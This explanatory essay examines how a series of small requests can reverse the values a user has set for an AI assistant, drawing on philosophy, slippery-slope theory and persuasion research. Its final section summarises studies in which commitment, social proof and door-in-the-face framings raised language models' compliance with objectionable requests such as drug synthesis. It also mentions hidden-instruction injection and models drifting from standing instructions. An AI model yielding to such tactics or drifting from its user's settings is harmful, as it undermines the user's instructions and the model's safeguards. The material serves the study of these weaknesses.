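# How a series of small requests can reverse the values a user has set for an AI assistant

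## What a value profile is and how small requests can undo it

A *value profile* is a user's standing statement of the values and priorities an AI assistant should follow. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude accept standing instructions, which a user writes once and which then apply to later conversations. Many of these instructions concern form, such as short answers, formal English or no emojis. Others concern what the user cares about, such as putting privacy before convenience, candour before tact, or family before work.

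Users sometimes make requests that don't fit their profile. A *step* is a single request that conflicts mildly with the profile, and an *incremental escalation* is a sequence of steps in which each goes a little further than the last. The *departure* is the distance between what the assistant now does and what the user wrote in the profile. Small steps can add up to a large departure, and in the extreme case the assistant serves the opposite of what the user wrote, although the user never decided on that.

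### Where a profile sits and what the model does with it

In ChatGPT's Personalization settings, users can choose a base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. *Memory and preferences*, an independent user guide, describes two boxes for custom instructions, one for what ChatGPT should know about the user and one for how it should respond, and a separate memory for individual facts. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* lists account-wide instructions, project instructions, and styles.

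Memory differs from the other places because it can contain text the user didn't write. According to Syracuse University's advice on Claude, the software adds things the user mentions over time, and the user can also ask it to remember something. A profile can therefore mix sentences the user wrote with others the software derived from conversation. Companies that build applications on a model can also use the *system prompt*, text that the developer places before the conversation and that the user typically does not see.

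Wherever the profile is stored, it reaches the model as text. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, defines the model's input as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies its source. The profile is a passage in that input, alongside everything the user and the assistant have written since. Anthropic tells administrators that an organization's standing instructions accompany every message its members send, and advises keeping those instructions short.

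The profile stays the same length while the conversation grows, so fifty words about family and rest may be most of the input at the first request and a tiny fraction of it at the fortieth. OpenAI says that ChatGPT also shortens the history of very long conversations, favoring the newest and most relevant parts, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. A priority that a user stated only in the first message can be lost this way.

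Writing a profile is one form of *steering*, which means making a model express chosen values. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, compared it with a second form. Steering by prompt puts an instruction in plain language into the input. Steering by activations changes the numbers that the model computes internally while it produces an answer. The researchers take examples of text that express one value and examples that express the opposing value, average the model's internal activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, *a*. While the model generates a reply, they add that direction to the activation *h* at a chosen layer:

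*h*′ = *h* + α*a*

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and the sign of α sets which of the two values the push favours. A large α makes the text worse.

Someone who fills in a settings page is steering the model by prompt, since the other method, adding a direction inside the model, requires access to its internals. Later text can contradict a written instruction, whereas the added direction is not part of the conversation. Neither method guarantees a lasting effect. In ten-turn conversations, steering that seemed to work early on often faded or reversed.

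### From nine to one in eight requests

Take a user who asks the assistant to put rest and family before work and sets the strength of that priority at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0 work always comes first, at 10 rest and family always do, and at 5 they count equally. Over the following weeks the user makes eight requests. Each lowers by 1 the priority that the assistant in practice gives to rest and family. (The numbers are part of the example; nobody measured them.)

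| Request | Priority of rest and family in practice |
|---|---|
| None yet; the profile as the user wrote it | 9 |
| Answer "just this email" to a client on a Saturday | 8 |
| Go through the work inbox once this weekend for anything urgent | 7 |
| Move the family walk by an hour to make room for a call | 6 |
| Set aside this Saturday morning for a report | 5 |
| Decline a family lunch, because the report is late | 4 |
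| Set aside every Saturday morning for work | 3 |
| Arrange family visits only where the work calendar leaves room | 2 |
| Plan every Sunday as a working day | 1 |

The user never asked for a 1, and would presumably have refused if the assistant had proposed at the outset to run the household calendar that way. On this scale, 1 is as far below the midpoint as 9 is above it. Work overtakes rest and family at the fifth request, the declined lunch, but the wording of that request doesn't mark it as a turning point. An assistant that compares each request only with the one before finds a difference of 1 every time, even though the total departure from the profile has reached 8.

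A filter for harmful requests would not help either, since answering email on a Saturday harms nobody. Most earlier work steered a model towards something plainly desirable, such as safety, and away from its opposite. With cases like this one in mind, Liscio and colleagues instead paired values that are both respectable, such as personal autonomy and respect for traditions, either of which may suit a given person. Work and family are a similar pair. A setting of 1 is acceptable for someone who wants it, so the only possible problem with the final state in the example is that this user may not want it.

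### The developers' rules on earlier and later instructions

OpenAI has the more explicit rules. Their core is the chain of command, a framework for deciding which instructions apply when some of them conflict. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec sets out five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root rules, which nobody can override; system rules from OpenAI; developers' instructions; users' instructions; and guidelines, which context alone can displace. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. Higher levels override lower ones, and an instruction lapses once a later message at the same level contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. If it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using the time between messages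 as a clue.

That list of levels has no separate entry for a user's saved settings. An instruction takes the level of the message that contains it, so the profile's authority depends largely on how an application passes it to the model. If the profile is in a user message, any later request that contradicts the 9 overrides it. The 9 would outrank that request if the profile were in a developer message. However, OpenAI tells the model to respect the intent of an instruction as well as its wording, so the model would have to work out whether the developer meant to stop users from making exceptions to their own settings.

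OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote the current edition, dated October 29, 2026, because models now need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment where their instructions do not address a situation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with its predecessor in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

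The Model Spec has a new subsection, "Consider context carefully", that bears directly on the example. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says it covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's picture of what a person prefers. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade publication KIberblick, gives the details. A model should not save a request from one particular context as a lasting preference unless the user asks it to. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Where something is unclear or sensitive, or where a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically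 should check with the user before paying into an account whose bank details have changed.

These rules give limited protection against the eight requests. They forbid the assistant from concluding, after a few busy weekends, that the user no longer cares about the family, and from planning a ninth concession unasked. But all eight requests are explicit. If the profile counts as a user instruction, the rules allow each request to override it for the matter at hand, and the later ones, which say "every Saturday" and "every Sunday", override it permanently. The saved text may still contain the 9, so the user can open the settings and see the old priority while the assistant behaves as though it were a 1.

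Another passage could help the assistant catch the problem. OpenAI wants its model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or to a chance to think more deliberately. Its example, which Mowshowitz quotes, is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model may raise such considerations, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. In the example of the eight requests, the assistant could therefore mention the 9 before it books the Sundays, but would have to book them if the user still wants them. When to speak up during the eight requests is a matter of judgment.

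Anthropic gives its customers more practical advice. It describes account-wide instructions as ones that Claude "should consider in responses", which is weaker than promising that Claude will follow them. It also warns administrators that if an organization's instructions contradict each other, Claude may not follow either one reliably. A standing instruction that clashes with a later request poses the same kind of difficulty, though the warning doesn't cover that case. Mowshowitz sees a difference of principle between the two companies' documents, with OpenAI's consisting of rules of action and Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizing character and virtue.

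All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI itself concedes that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Six explanations of one transcript

Someone who reads only the eight requests and the assistant's eight obliging replies can't tell which of at least six possible histories produced them.

A series of small requests could be an *attack by someone else*, in which a person other than the user causes the steps to turn the assistant against the user's profile. OpenAI's example of third-party influence is a website with hidden malicious instructions, and by default its models should give no authority to quoted text or tool outputs. Hidden text like this leaves a trace in the record, but nothing there would show that a colleague had typed the requests on the user's unlocked laptop.

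A user may type every word of a request and still be acting under *pressure*, which is influence that produces a request or a concession without giving a reason the user would accept on reflection. Urgency, flattery and repetition all work this way. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pressure can make a model overwrite what it knows about a user. Its test dialogues use six kinds: appeals to authority, to what others do, to emotion, to urgency, to a favour owed and to the relationship. People put the same kinds of pressure on each other. A manager who writes on a Saturday that everyone else is already online is using at least two of them.

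Alternatively, the user may have made the requests to test whether the setting holds, not to get what they asked for. In that case, the user would be disappointed if the assistant complied. Tests can also have real results. For example, if the assistant declines a lunch during a test, the lunch has really been declined. Under the current Model Spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when the task looks like an evaluation.

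A *one-off exception* is a departure from the profile that the user wants once, such as "just this email", with the profile unchanged afterwards. This explanation fits the first five requests well but "every Sunday" poorly, unless the user had a busy season in mind and forgot to say when it ends.

With *drift*, the explanation lies in the model, whose behaviour moves away from its instructions over a conversation, whatever the cause. An assistant that still gave the 9 its full weight might have found another hour for the report and saved the lunch, or asked before it gave up all the Sundays. An assistant that had drifted would get the same requests, but its replies would show that it no longer gave the profile much weight. One possible cause is the model's *baseline leaning*, the value it favours when nobody steers it. Liscio and colleagues found that all three models they tried favoured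 concern for everyone's welfare over power, and self-direction over security.

Finally, the user may have undergone a *genuine change*, a lasting shift in values that the user endorses. For example, they may have started a company and be happier for it. The profile is then out of date, the 1 is correct, and an assistant that defended the 9 would be holding the user to what they used to want. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about software that records a user's preferences. Such software can lose what the user really wants if it treats every passing cue as a change, but it fails a user whose preferences have changed if it never updates the record.

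These histories can also overlap. A user may give in to a manager in the first week, make a real exception in the second, and discover by the sixth that working Sundays suits them. The right reply to the eighth request depends on which history is true, but the transcript mostly lacks the facts that would settle this: who was typing, what the manager had written that morning, and whether the user would still choose to work on Sundays once the deadline had passed.

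## Why every step can pass while the total does not

An assistant can compare a new request with two different things: the state it reached with the last request it accepted, or the profile as the user first wrote it. Write *x*₀ for the setting in the profile and *x*ₖ for the setting in practice after the *k*-th request. A *step check* allows the request if

|*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₋₁| ≤ *e*

and a *total check* allows it if

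|*x*ₖ − *x*₀| ≤ *d*

where *e* is the largest change the assistant will accept at once and *d* the largest departure it will accept overall. Suppose every request moves the setting by exactly *e* in the same direction. The step check allows all of them, for as long as the user keeps asking. The departure after *k* requests is *ke*, however, and this exceeds *d* as soon as *k* is greater than *d*/*e*. A smaller *e* postpones that moment but doesn't prevent it.

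In the weekend example, every step has size 1, so with *e* = 1.5 all eight requests pass the step check. With *d* = 3, the first three also pass the total check, since they take the setting from 9 to 6. The fourth, which sets aside a Saturday morning for the report, fails the total check because it would bring the total departure to 4.

If there are at most *n* requests, setting *e* to *d*/*n* guarantees a total within *d*. But for eight requests and a *d* of 3, *e* would be 0.375, and the first email would fail the check. If the number of requests has no limit, no *e* above zero can guarantee a total within *d*.

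The total check allows a single jump of 3, which the step check would stop, so there is a case for running both. The total check also works only if *x*₀ stays fixed. If the software saves each exception to memory and then treats the saved text as the profile, *x*₀ moves with the requests and the total check becomes the step check. Both checks also need a number for each request, which somebody has to estimate.

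### The self-torturer

People face the same problem when they make decisions without an assistant. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes it as a common predicament in which repeating an act has significant bad effects over time, although the effects of any one act are insubstantial. The standard example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

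The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week he can compare all the settings, but then he must return to his current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are excruciating.

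He prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings, because the two feel the same and the higher one makes him richer. But he prefers 0 to 1,000, even though he would have earned $10 million by the time he reached 1,000. His preferences run in a circle: 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, and then 0 over 1,000. Philosophers call such preferences *intransitive*. If he follows them week by week, he ends up at a setting he finds completely unacceptable.

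The user with the weekend requests is better off than the self-torturer in one way, since next Saturday can be free again, but worse off in another, because the self-torturer knows that the offers will keep coming. Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes a variant closer to the user's position. In it, an amnesiac self-torturer forgets every earlier stage, believes that an accidental injury causes his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable each time he accepts, even if he ends up in agony, whereas an ordinary self-torturer who ends up there seems irrational. An assistant that judges each request in a fresh conversation, with no record of the others, is much like the amnesiac.

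The standard theory of rational choice faults the ordinary self-torturer's preferences, because they run in a circle and so can't rank the settings from best to worst. Tenenbaum and Raffman find that verdict unhelpful on its own, because each preference looks so ordinary. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy tried to explain the fault. They suggested that the self-torturer try the settings in various orders and describe how each one feels. He will describe the lowest and highest settings differently, so somewhere in between there must be neighbours that differ slightly in how often he calls them "moderately painful", perhaps 3.7% of the time at one and 4% at the next. In their view, he should treat this as evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. A step he can't feel then still adds pain on average, and at some point the money no longer makes up for it.

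Tenenbaum and Raffman respond with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. Each choice is then identical to the last, so under the standard theory a rational person would either always smoke or never smoke. Someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to avoid too great a risk would count as irrational, which is hard to believe.

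Quinn's answer was to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Michael Bratman defends a similar view. He argues that a self-torturer who planned to stop at setting 25 but is tempted to go on should ask what would happen next. Bratman thinks the self-torturer would probably continue to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he might stop at 26, with more money and a pain he can't distinguish from the pain at 25. They see nothing irrational in that. A rational person can stop without a plan, since the end of the series is plainly unacceptable.

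The total check is a plan of this kind, with *d* as the stopping point, and the same objection applies to it, since a limit of 4 might have served the user just as well as a limit of 3. But Bratman's prediction, though doubtful for rational people, is true of an assistant that runs only the step check. If the assistant lets the setting pass 25, that check won't stop it at 26 or at 900.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call *vague projects*, such as writing a book, which have no definite moment of completion. No particular hour of writing is necessary, but a writer who skips every hour in which something else would be more pleasant will never finish the book. Buying milk on the way home is different, because if there are seven shops on the route and you have passed six, you have to stop at the seventh. A vague project requires only that you do enough over the whole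 period, and it permits you to work on it at any moment, even when something else would be preferable just then. A pattern of actions can therefore be irrational even though no single action in it is. They call this "top-down irrationality".

Putting rest and family before work looks like a vague project. No single Saturday is indispensable, and declining one lunch does most families little harm. On this account, there may be no single request among the eight at which things went wrong, so it may be a mistake to search for one. The fault is in the weeks taken together, and only a check that covers all of them can find it. The permission also lets the user keep a Saturday free without having to show that this particular Saturday is worth more than the report.

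Not everyone accepts this appeal to vague projects. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that they are just instances of the sorites paradox, in which taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking enough of them does. If so, Elson argues, they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), questions whether people have such projects at all. According to the post, our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, and it would be strange for a writer to aim for some vague standard of "good enough".

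If family time is graded in the same way, each of the eight requests caused a real loss, and the step check was wrong to treat a small loss as none. An assistant could then in principle do without *d* and grant a request only if its benefit outweighed the loss, using the weight the user gave to family in the profile. It would still be comparing requests with the profile, not with last week. It would also need to know how much family time had already gone, since the last free Sunday in a month is probably worth more than the first. The dispute therefore matters less for the design of a check than one might expect, because on either view a check needs the original profile and a record of what has happened since.

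A user with circular preferences can't rank every outcome, but may still be able to set a limit by saying which ones are out of the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar proposal by the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which some outcomes in a preference loop can count as acceptable and others as unacceptable. It is easier to write "never every weekend" in a profile than to state exactly how many reports a Saturday is worth.

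### Slippery slopes inside one person

None of this explains why somebody would keep asking for the next step. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh collects explanations for the political case. He defines a slippery slope as a situation in which a decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about a decision B, which you oppose. The definition refers to others because the article is about voters, legislators and judges who disagree with each other. People who fear that supporting A will lead them to support B themselves appear only in a footnote. Volokh puts them outside the article's scope but allows that some of the framework might apply to them.

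Volokh's *small change tolerance* fits best. People have little time, so they think hard about large changes and let small ones through. Volokh compares them to the frog of the parable, which supposedly stays in slowly heated water because it senses changes in temperature and not the temperature itself. The step check has the same limitation. Aristotle, whom Volokh quotes, saw the same mistake in people who spend a fortune in small sums and reason that "if each part is little, then the whole is little". A user who makes a quick request about one email isn't reviewing their priorities in life, and it would be odd if they did.

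One step can also make the next cheaper or easier. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to put plain video cameras on its street lamps. At the outset, 56% of voters support the plain cameras, but only 42% would pay for cameras with face recognition. Once the town has paid for the plain cameras, 60% support adding the face recognition software. A single user has no swing voters, but setup work can have a similar effect. After the user has connected the work inbox to the assistant and told clients to expect replies on Saturdays, the next working Saturday takes less arranging.

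The camera vote also depends on people who prefer either extreme to the middle, a pattern Volokh calls *multi-peaked preferences*. They would rather have no cameras, but once the money is spent they want the full system. One person can feel the same way about a weekend, preferring to keep it free but willing to spend it on the report if calls have already broken it up. That person can go from protecting the weekend to working through it without changing their mind about anything.

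Other mechanisms do change minds. People often take a law's existence as a sign that it is justified, and a user who has worked three Saturdays may similarly conclude that Saturday work fits their priorities. Volokh expects such inferences mainly where people have no strong view already, so they should affect a priority of 9 less than a priority of 6. People also tend to favour the middle option. In an experiment Volokh describes, half of one group judged a mid-level camera a better deal than a low-end one. When a second group could also choose a high-end model, the mid-level camera beat the low-end one by more than two and a half to one. A user who has already given up Saturday mornings may likewise come to see whole Saturdays as the moderate option, between mornings and entire weekends.

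Much of the rest doesn't apply here, because slippery slopes that depend on political power shifting between groups, or on one court following another, have no obvious counterpart in one user's requests.

One of Volokh's remedies does apply to assistants, though. If a constitution rules out B, people can vote for a modest A without worrying where it will lead. A limit on the total change could likewise let an assistant answer the Saturday email without fuss, because the email couldn't lead to a change larger than *d*. Volokh also considers a presumption against even small changes unless their supporters show great benefits, but that would have an assistant arguing with its user over the first email.

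### Limits on how far a system moves its user

The numbers in the weekend example measure what the assistant does. The user's own preferences may move as well, and the assistant may be among the things that move them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on this second kind of movement, the change that a system causes in a person. They write θₜ for the person's preferences at time *t*, π for the system's policy (its way of choosing what to do), and π₀ for a comparison policy, such as one that intervenes as little as possible. The gap between the preferences one would expect under the two policies is

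Δ(*t*) = dist( E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀] )

where E stands for the expected value and dist for some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if it meets two conditions:

Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*  and  Δ(*t*) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every *t*.

*B* limits the total influence over the period, and Kanwal and Tran present δₘₐₓ as a limit on its speed. As they write it, however, δₘₐₓ caps the size of the gap at each moment, so it is similar to the total check. A true speed limit would cap how much the gap grows from one moment to the next. If a system moves a user's preferences one point further from the comparison every week for eight weeks, it exceeds a δₘₐₓ of 3 in the fourth week, but a cap of 1.5 on weekly growth would never stop it. The sum depends on time as well as distance, so the eight gaps add up to 36, the same as a steady gap of one point that lasts for 36 weeks.

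The proposal differs from a check against the profile mainly in its use of a comparison policy. Suppose the user has founded a company and would have come to prefer working Sundays whatever the assistant did. The gap is then zero, although the departure from the profile is 8. This result is attractive if the change is genuine. But the gap is also zero if a manager's messages caused the change and the user would have given in with any assistant. The proposal limits the system's own effect on the user's preferences, but it does not protect against a gradual departure from the profile that the system merely goes along with.

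Much therefore depends on the choice of π₀. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. They concede that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's path already includes serious harm, such as addiction. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it does not specify the values of *B* and δₘₐₓ or the measure of distance. Nobody can observe the preferences a person would have had under a policy that never ran, so any real system would have to estimate them.

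### Agreeing to the steps and agreeing to the result

Suppose the user complains in the ninth week about the state of the family calendar, and the developer answers that the user agreed to everything in it. The user did agree to each entry, but it doesn't follow that they agreed to the calendar as a whole. Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker accepts the risk of each next cigarette but rejects the risk of all of them together, and can honestly do both. Tenenbaum and Raffman also point out that the self-torturer would never choose the last setting if he had to make a single choice among all of them. The same test could be given to the user by showing them every setting from 9 down to 1 before the first request and asking them to pick one. If they wouldn't have picked 1, their eight agreements are poor evidence that they wanted it.

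The argument is weaker for someone who knows the total. The two self-torturers take identical steps, but we judge them differently because one knows how he got there and what is coming. A user who sees the whole series and keeps asking has agreed to something close to the result. Requests also differ in how much of the result they reveal. "Just this email" reveals nothing about Sundays, but a user who asks the assistant to plan every Sunday as a working day has knowingly given up Sundays. That user may still not have considered how the new rule combines with the earlier ones about Saturday mornings and family visits.

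A more serious reply is that people often reach their considered views by steps. Few people change careers or leave a religion in one decision. Most try something, see how it suits them and go a little further. Kanwal and Tran collect support for this from philosophy and psychology. John Dewey argued that goals emerge during action and that people adjust them as they see what happens. In experiments, people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Working on a Saturday may be a trial of this sort, and the user may learn something from it.

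The profile, however, may deserve less respect than its position suggests. What people say they prefer depends on how the question is worded and on whether they have to choose, rate or put a price on the options. The same is true of a 9 that somebody typed into a settings page. If the assistant holds the user to that 9 indefinitely, it puts an earlier preference above the present one, even though the user has since lived with the consequences. Tenenbaum and Raffman's objection to fixed plans applies fully here. If setting 26 is acceptable and the person prefers it, an old intention to stop at 25 is a weak reason to forbid it.

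But the present self isn't a neutral judge either. Kanwal and Tran include a condition they call *reflective endorsement*, which evaluates the whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end of it. The slide may have produced those preferences. Someone who has become used to working Sundays through two months of small concessions may well endorse the whole two months. Kanwal and Tran also use other conditions, including limits on influence.

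The reply is convincing against a limit that makes the assistant refuse, but much less so against one that makes it stop and show the user the total. At the fourth request, the assistant could point out that the priority of rest and family is about to fall to 5, from 9 in the profile, and ask whether the user wants that. The present self then decides about the total, which none of the earlier requests mentioned. The wording of the question will somewhat influence the answer, as it did when the user wrote the profile.

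If a yes also moves the reference point to 5, the check starts again from there. With *d* = 3, the next three requests pass, and the eighth, which would bring the setting to 1, prompts a second question. Two yeses are then enough to reverse the profile, so the second question should mention the original 9 as well as the 5.

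## Whether small first requests make larger ones succeed

A step check measures only how far a request moves the setting, not what the user asked for before. Among people, someone who has granted a small favour is sometimes more willing to grant a larger one, which psychologists call the *foot-in-the-door* effect. If assistants show it too, small requests pass unnoticed and each one the assistant grants also makes it more likely to grant the next.

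### People who have already said yes

The American psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the effect in 1966. In their first experiment, they telephoned housewives and asked them to let a group of men into their homes to list and classify every household product. About 22% of the women who received only this request agreed, compared with 53% of those the researchers had called a few days earlier with some easy questions about their soaps.

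The women in the second group also knew the caller a little, and that alone might have made them agree to the visit. To test this, Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. In one, the women agreed to answer the questions about soap, but the caller then told them that the interview would take place later. In the other, they only heard about the organisation behind the survey. About 33% and 28% respectively agreed to the visit, and neither figure was reliably above 22%. Doing the small favour mattered more than agreeing to it or talking to the caller.

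In the second experiment, the researchers asked homeowners to put a large billboard urging careful driving in their front yards. Of the homeowners who received only this request, 17% agreed. Two weeks earlier, a different person had made an easier request to four other groups. In the group asked to put up a small sign about safe driving, 76% later agreed to the billboard. The other three groups were asked to sign a petition about safe driving, put up a sign about keeping California beautiful, or sign a petition about keeping California beautiful. In each of these groups, 47% or 48% later agreed to the billboard.

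The second request came two weeks after the first and from a different person, which rules out some simple explanations. People who accepted the billboard weren't obliging someone they already knew, and any good mood from the first conversation had had time to fade. However, the groups were small. The 76% is 19 of 25 people and the 17% is 4 of 24, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 59-point difference runs from about 37 to 82 points.

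*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has obtained an effect that large since, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, tend to find small ones. The paper also describes repeats of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. The first request helped in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no reliable difference in either country. People had also become less willing to comply in general. A first request can work only if the person grants it, so growing distrust of strangers might explain part of the decline. The numbers from 1966 are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect among people.

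Freedman and Fraser thought that the first favour changes how people see themselves. Someone who puts up a small sign, with no payment or threat to explain it, starts to feel like "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Daryl Bem developed this idea into *self-perception theory*, which holds that people often work out their own attitudes from what they do, as an observer would. A rival explanation is that people who have taken a position want to act *consistently* with it, which requires no new view of themselves. The two are hard to tell apart because both predict that agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to the next. Dolinski (2009) reported results that seriously challenge the self-perception account. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, defends it and suggests that there may be two foot-in-the-door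 strategies that work in different ways.

If self-perception is at work, the steps taken under the least pressure could change the user with the weekend requests the most. The user can attribute a Saturday reply to a manager's demand, but if they answer a client freely, they have no such outside explanation and may conclude that they are someone who works at weekends.

### An easy request before a hard one

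The psychologist Robert Cialdini's *commitment* principle turns the consistency explanation into a persuasion technique. It is one of his seven principles of influence, all of which he and other researchers recently tested on language models. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making regulated drugs. They chose six substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so that persuasion could change how often they complied. The results therefore don't show how often these models help with drug requests in general.

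For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. They ran every combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompts 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another model rated the answers as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human raters.

Compliance averaged 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Commitment, where the model had already helped with an easier request of the same kind, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Unity, an appeal to a shared identity such as family, raised it from 23% to 45%. Social proof, the suggestion that others do the same, raised it from 57% to 76%. Authority, scarcity, liking and reciprocity each added 7 to 10 percentage points. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and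 principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19.

The researchers' preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), had found a much larger rise on the older GPT-4o mini, from about 33% to 72%. They had two explanations for the difference. The older model didn't reason before it answered, and the request in that study, to insult the user, was milder. The newer models sometimes recognised the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that "the user is trying to butter me up", but recognising it didn't make them immune.

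Meincke and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a ranking of the principles, because much depends on how each one is worded in the prompt. In their published example of commitment, the control contains only the hard request, while the other version adds a complete earlier exchange. In that exchange the model complies once, but the exchange also adds relevant technical material to the conversation. Either could raise the compliance rate, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

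The researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. They think the most likely cause is training, because models learn from human writing, in which people follow through on commitments, and then from human ratings that reward cooperative answers. This explanation doesn't require a model to have a self-image, since it could be repeating a pattern that is common in the text it learned from.

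### A large request before a small one

Users also make a large request first and then settle for a smaller one. Someone might ask the assistant to plan every Sunday as a working day and, when it objects, ask for only this Sunday. Psychologists call this sequence *door-in-the-face* when the requester expects the refusal and wanted only the smaller thing. In a field experiment that Cialdini and colleagues published in 1975, it raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%.

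*Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a recent replication of door-in-the-face that put the original questions to 410 people on the campus of the University of Cologne and found nearly the same pattern. The effect is smaller across many studies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a pooled odds ratio of 1.46, which would raise a compliance rate of 16.7% only to about 23%. The technique also needs narrower conditions than the billboard experiment did. The two requests have to come in one continuing interaction without a delay, and the effect can reverse if a different person makes the second request.

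Jordan tried the technique on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that were available in August 2026. Each of 60 small requests asked for the model's opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a particular criticism. The large version of each request asked the model to rank every institution of that kind, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed foolish or brainwashed. Jordan put each small request to each model ten times on its own, ten times after the large version, and ten times after a harmless factual question on the same topic. Two judge models scored every answer, and an answer counted as compliance only if both scored it that way.

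| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After the large request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol (OpenAI) | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
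| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

Making the large request first more than doubled compliance with the small one on Opus 5 and nearly eliminated it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models answered the small request about equally often when it came alone. It raised compliance on four of Anthropic's models, lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no reliable difference on the other two. Greater capability doesn't explain the split, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but its compliance rose less.

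A fourth condition, in which the model had first refused a large request about something else, helps explain it. Compliance with the small request rose on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but fell significantly on five models, by as much as 30.5 points. On all nine models, however, the small request succeeded at least slightly more often after the model had refused a larger version of it than after an unrelated refusal. Jordan concludes that the concession itself helps somewhat on every model, and that the model families differ in how they respond to any earlier refusal. One possible explanation is that a model follows the same policy as in its last reply. It can name one institution and remain consistent with its refusal to rank them all, but it can't do the same by writing a shorter set of harmful instructions after refusing to write a longer one.

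That would also explain why the gain disappeared on refused requests from standard tests. On those, Opus 5 complied 13.3 percentage points less often after a larger version of the request than when Jordan asked directly. Most of these requests were for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 of them to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 every time, so the kind of answer requested can matter far more than what came before the request.

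The harmless-question column shows that an easy first exchange lowered compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. This seems to contradict the commitment result, although the two studies share three models. Jordan notes that on GPT-5 mini, earlier compliance in the commitment condition doubled the share of answers that weren't refusals, from 32.7% to 65.8%. The harmless question cut compliance on the same model from 46.0% to 11.5%.

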